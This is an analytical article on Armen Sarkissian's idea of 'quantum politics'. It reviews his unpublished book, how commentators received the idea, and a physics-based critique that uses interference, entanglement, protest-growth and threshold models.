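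"Small is powerful, if it is smart," Sarkissian told Fox 11. In 2018 his example of something small with unexpected power was a single person with a smartphone. By 2026 it was usually a country such as Estonia or Singapore. The two claims need different evidence, because a state has a government, a budget and an army. Singapore's success also owes a great deal to the kind of central planning and strong institutions that quantum politics was supposed to be making less important.

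### The promised book

Sarkissian has been promising a full account of the theory since January 2019.

| Date | Title | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | *Quantum Behavior of Global Risks* | Nearly complete, to appear that spring |
| January 2020 | None reported | 600 pages, to appear "soon" |
| August 2020 | *A Quantum World*, with Hayk Sarkissian | In progress |
| October 2021 | None reported, with Hayk Sarkissian | "Just finished" |
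| May 2025 | None given in the lecture | 400 pages, due that autumn |

These may be versions of one manuscript or several different ones. The 2020 essay suggests at least one fresh start. Sarkissian had already spoken of a 600-page book in January, but his son Hayk then spent the lockdown writing up their conversations and sending him draft chapters. The Bologna speech was the preface, "Introducing a Quantum World".

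Some biographies credit Sarkissian with a book that seems to have still been in progress when they listed it. Global Neighbours' *Dr Armen Sarkissian* calls him the author of *Art of Diplomacy - Quantum Politics*, and the Milken Institute, an American think tank, shortens the title to *Quantum Politics*. UCLA's notice for the 2025 lecture also lists the longer title, but the moderator, Kal Raustiala, said at the event that Sarkissian had told him the book was "coming out this fall". No published edition under either title has been found.

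*The Small States Club*, published in 2023, is separate from Sarkissian's planned book on quantum politics. Its publisher, Hurst, calls it "part memoir, part manifesto". Sarkissian said at UCLA that it examines nine successful small states and then Armenia, which he does not consider successful. Fox 11 named only *The Small States Club* when it introduced him in 2026, after the book on quantum politics was due.

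## How have commentators received it, and does the comparison with physics hold?

There is no published book on quantum politics, so commentators have had to judge Sarkissian's idea from speeches, interviews and a newspaper essay. Most journalists and policy writers welcomed it without testing it. Jim Al-Khalili, the only physicist known to have questioned it in public, doubted the parallel with quantum theory but agreed that the world was becoming harder to manage. Checking Sarkissian's examples against the physics supports much the same conclusion.

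### The press

The Financial Times article of September 2018 was friendly. According to Panorama.am, it recommended studying Donald Trump "rather than sneering" at him. The newspaper also asked Al-Khalili for an outside opinion; later coverage rarely included one.

A columnist for The Week stretched the physics further than Sarkissian had. She wrote that particles "know" whether someone is looking at them, and even whether someone plans to look, and compared this with telepathy and with politicians who anticipate the public's reaction. Physicists don't claim that particles know such things. Her political example was Jeff Flake, an American senator who asked for an FBI inquiry into a Supreme Court nominee after two women confronted him in a lift and the video spread. But Flake changed his mind because people spoke to him, which is ordinary persuasion. She also thought quantum politics was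 "probably as old as humankind", whereas Sarkissian considers it new.

In *No absolutes, no certainty*, a New Year column for the South China Morning Post, Sheng wrote that Sarkissian had used "quantum politics" to describe Trump's habit of discarding staff and reversing policies. This seems to be a mistake. In the 2018 article and in CFI.co, the journalists applied the idea to Trump, while Sarkissian spoke of leaders in general. Jane Melia, an executive at QuintessenceLabs, which sells quantum security products, was a rare dissenter. On the company's blog, she repeated Sarkissian's argument with interest but concluded, "I prefer to keep my politics classical."

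Other writers have made the comparison without him. Quartz's *Want to understand how Trump happened?* asked in 2016 whether anyone could understand geopolitics without understanding "its physics". Aris (2026), in *Welcome to quantum geopolitics*, reported the Ukrainian businessman Oleksandr Dombrovsky's view that security guarantees have turned into probabilities and that a country can be friend and enemy at once. The comparison evidently comes easily to people trying to explain Trump, but that does not show that it is right.

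Much of the remaining coverage is Sarkissian's own publicity. His office published his speeches and reposted flattering interviews, including the Financial Times profile that appears on its site as *President Armen Sarkissians interview* (2019) and the one in which Thornhill called him "a distinguished scientist". Armenpress, the state news agency, relayed the office's statements. HowTheLightGetsIn was advertising a talk, and the praise it printed from Henry Kissinger is about small states, not quantum politics. Fox 11 Los Angeles quoted only Sarkissian. These sources are useful for establishing what he said, but they are poor evidence of whether he convinced anyone.

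### Scientists and policy writers

Al-Khalili is a professor of physics at the University of Surrey. Panorama.am's summary does not give his reasons, but his scepticism carries some weight because he is open to finding quantum effects in unexpected places. He and the biologist Johnjoe McFadden wrote *Life on the Edge*, which argues that such effects matter inside living cells. Sarkissian was reading that book in the evenings when he wrote his 2020 essay.

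A second physicist, Massimo Inguscio, was president of Italy's National Research Council when he met Sarkissian in Rome in November 2018. Armenpress' *Italian National Research Council President greatly interested in Armenian President's global risks* reports that he was especially interested in new ways of managing risks. The report came from Sarkissian's presidential office, and the two men also discussed scientific cooperation, so Inguscio may only have been polite. Sarkissian is also the only source for Kissinger's and Joseph Nye's interest in the theory.

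Klaus Schwab and Thierry Malleret gave the idea its widest circulation in *COVID-19: The Great Reset*. In the passage Kocharyan quotes, they treat it as a point about complexity, which may overwhelm politicians' ability "to make well informed decisions". Malleret was not an impartial commentator, since he founded the Summit of Minds, where Sarkissian was a keynote speaker in 2018. When the summit came to Armenia the next year, Sarkissian opened it and called it "a unique think-tank", according to the Office of the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian announced the opening of the Armenian Summit of Minds*.

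### Quantum international relations

Scholars have developed a similar idea at much greater length. Quantum international relations, a programme associated with James Der Derian and Alexander Wendt, applies quantum concepts to world politics. Wendt goes well beyond Sarkissian by proposing that consciousness is a quantum process and that people are "walking wave functions".

Sarkissian has a small place in this literature. Del Rosso (2022), in *Making the Case for Quantum International Relations*, mentions him in one sentence, as a statesman who called for "a reassessment of modern politics guided by the principles of quantum physics". Del Rosso works for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that paid for some of the programme's meetings and for the book that contains his essay. He cites Sarkissian's 2020 Financial Times essay, but the phrase doesn't appear there. It appears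 in the 2019 CFI.co article, without quotation marks, as the journalist's paraphrase. The phrase summarises Sarkissian's view fairly, but he may never have said it.

The most useful criticism comes from Jackson's *Indeterminate Innovation* (2023), which reviews the volume that Der Derian and Wendt edited, not Sarkissian's work. Jackson begins with sports commentators who say that a team "has momentum". Nobody can calculate that momentum the way physicists can calculate a ball's. The word also misleads, because it suggests that the team is being carried along when its players are still working for every point.

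Jackson asks whether quantum terms work any better in politics. Only one contributor, David Orrell, who writes about money, uses the mathematics of quantum theory. Several others reach conclusions already found in feminist theory, systems theory or the study of historical memory, and Jackson calls one such case "old wine in shiny new bottles". He also worries that terms from physics make an argument seem more authoritative than it is.

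Some of Sarkissian's admirers use quantum terms loosely. The Synergia Foundation's *Quantum Cognition in Modern Politics* (2022), from an Indian think tank, quotes him with approval and then calls acts of genocide "examples of quantum entanglement", on the grounds that the killers treat individuals as inseparable from their group. Killers do have this motive, but physics does not help to explain it. A slide deck on National Sun Yat-sen University's website, dated May 2026, puts the notice for one of his talks beside a proposal for "Quantum Democracy". The proposal's example is an online consultation about Uber in Taiwan, run on Pol.is, a program that uses ordinary statistics to sort participants into opinion groups.

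### Is the uncertainty new?

*Uncertain Futures*, a 2022 Substack essay, accepts "quantum" as a metaphor for people who mobilise online but rejects Sarkissian's account of history. He had told CFI.co that politics was predictable "until quite recently", but the essay argues that the calm after the Cold War was an exception, and that customers in Vienna's cafés in May 1914 had no idea war was coming.

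Sarkissian's reply about 1917 is that such upheavals now come more often. Counting them could test this, but he has not published a count. The essay does allow for one difference, which is that the crowds of the early 20th century joined mass parties, whereas today's often disperse without forming one. Armenia fits this pattern poorly, since its protest leader already had a party and became prime minister.

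The essay also offers "entropy" as an older term for disorder. In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For two possible outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). An election with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with odds of 90 to 10 has 0.47 bits. If politics has become less predictable, the best forecasts should have moved towards even odds. Sarkissian does not test whether they have, and the essay contains no such test.

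### Probabilities without numbers

Sarkissian is right that quantum theory deals in probabilities, but so do weather forecasts and insurance tables, which rest on no quantum theory. When a good forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about 70 of them. Quantum theory differs in how it combines probabilities. If a photon can reach a point through either of two slits, physicists add the two waves first and square the result afterwards:

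*P* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + 2√(*P*₁*P*₂) cos *φ*

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities with only one slit open, and *φ* measures how far the two waves are out of step. If each slit alone sends one photon a minute to a spot, the spot can receive anywhere from zero to four a minute with both open, depending on where it is. Under ordinary probability, the two rates would simply add, always giving two. None of Sarkissian's political examples shows this pattern.

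Sarkissian could reply that he means the regular behaviour of large crowds. He told CFI.co that quantum politics might be "a method of mathematics to predict what can happen in a human society". But he has not published the method, or any data to test it on. According to the Office of the President of Armenia, he said in Bologna that he hoped to return one day to give "a scientific lecture" and discuss the theory with scientists.

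### Entanglement and social networks

Social networks carry messages, but entanglement cannot. If a man in Yerevan and his cousin in Los Angeles both turn against a minister after reading the same post, the post explains their agreement. To show anything like entanglement, Sarkissian would need correlations that no shared information or message could produce, such as those between entangled photons, which can disagree 75 per cent of the time in a test where the classical limit is 50 per cent.

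Entanglement also decays quickly in warm surroundings, such as a crowded square, because the particles become linked with everything around them. Jackson cites a physicist's description of the equipment needed to protect the parts of a quantum computer, which must be kept colder than outer space.

Del Rosso points out another difference, though not as a criticism of Sarkissian. Quantum physics has always described an interconnected world, and its connections show "no apparent intensification" over the years, whereas Sarkissian's argument depends on people having become more connected.

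In his defence, Sarkissian usually says "interconnected" rather than "entangled", and the word is accurate in its everyday sense. The objection applies more strongly to Sheng, who says later in his column that entanglement is "popularly called the butterfly effect", the idea that a butterfly's wings might set off a distant storm. That effect belongs to classical chaos, since the butterfly disturbs the air and the disturbance travels and grows.

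### News feeds and measurement

Two people's news feeds differ because a platform sent them different reports, but two photons in exactly the same state can meet identical filters and still give different results. Jackson also notes that the outcome in quantum mechanics depends on how experimenters design and operate their apparatus, not on anyone's state of mind. The novelist Karl Schroeder, who tried a quantum metaphor of his own in *Quantum Politics* (2025), adds that particles have no intentions, while politicians deliberately shape what people see.

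Sarkissian can fairly answer that beliefs are part of political reality. If enough soldiers and officials think a government is finished, it will fall. But sociologists have called this a self-fulfilling prophecy since Robert Merton described it in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

Opinion polls are closer to quantum measurement than news feeds are, because asking one question can change the answer to the next. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 per cent of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 per cent did when asked about Al Gore first. In 2014 the psychologists Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and their colleagues used quantum probability to predict that the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both orders, even though the separate answers shift.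 They found that this held well across 70 American surveys. They borrowed the mathematics and did not need to assume that brains are quantum devices. Unlike Sarkissian's work, theirs includes a formula and data.

### Five people become 200,000

Sarkissian often treats disproportionate effects as a sign of the quantum world. In his 2020 essay he reasonably called human progress "non-linear", but non-linearity is common in classical systems, and Schrödinger's equation is linear. Others make the same mistake. *The Great Reset* describes pre-quantum physics as "linear", and *Quantum statecraft*, an Australian master's thesis in security studies, turns to quantum ideas partly on the grounds that classical theories of international relations are too linear.

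His account of the Armenian protests shows how little quantum physics the examples need. Growth from five people to an illustrative 200,000 in 14 days is a factor of 40,000, and the fourteenth root of 40,000 is about 2.13. So the crowd had to multiply by 2.13 each day, which happens if each participant brings in an average of 1.13 new people a day and nobody leaves:

*N*(*t*) = 5 × 2.13ᵗ

This gives about 1,000 people after a week, 44,000 after 12 days and 200,000 after 14. At the same rate, the protest would include all three million people in Armenia less than four days later, so in a realistic model, growth has to slow as fewer people willing to join are left. Epidemiologists use similar equations for infections.

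In the model, such a protest is also hard to forecast because its size depends on differences in recruitment that no government could measure in advance. If each participant recruits one person a day instead of 1.13, the crowd after two weeks is 82,000 instead of 200,000.

A single person can matter even more. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other now needs two, only the first person riots, even though the crowd is almost identical. The economist Timur Kuran later used the same kind of reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People had hidden their opposition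 until they saw others show theirs. This would also help to explain why Sarkissian expected the Soviet Union to last another hundred years.

### What does "quantum" add?

Sarkissian's best defence is that he never meant to offer a physical theory. He told CFI.co that quantum politics was a way of thinking, and that his background in physics entitled him to use it. As a metaphor, the idea can be defended against most of the objections above, since a metaphor does not need to match its source in every detail. The defence is weaker for his later statements, because in Bologna he asked his audience to understand "quantum" as an actual change as well as a metaphor.

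Even as a metaphor, quantum politics has an alternative in the study of complex systems, which already covers dense connections, sudden cascades, poor predictability and large effects from small causes, and has models that researchers can run and compare with events. Al-Khalili's agreement with Sarkissian was about complexity, as was the passage in *The Great Reset*. Quantum language may still be better at getting a politician's attention. The story of physicists who had to give up their common sense is memorable, and it is a useful reminder that experts can misread a new situation because the old rules served them so well, but it gives a minister no new rules to use.

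Sarkissian knows quantum mechanics well. At UCLA, he recalled lecturing on it in East Germany in the 1980s, with the young Angela Merkel in the audience. But the unit he founded in Yerevan to model complex systems on computers is probably more relevant to the politics he describes.
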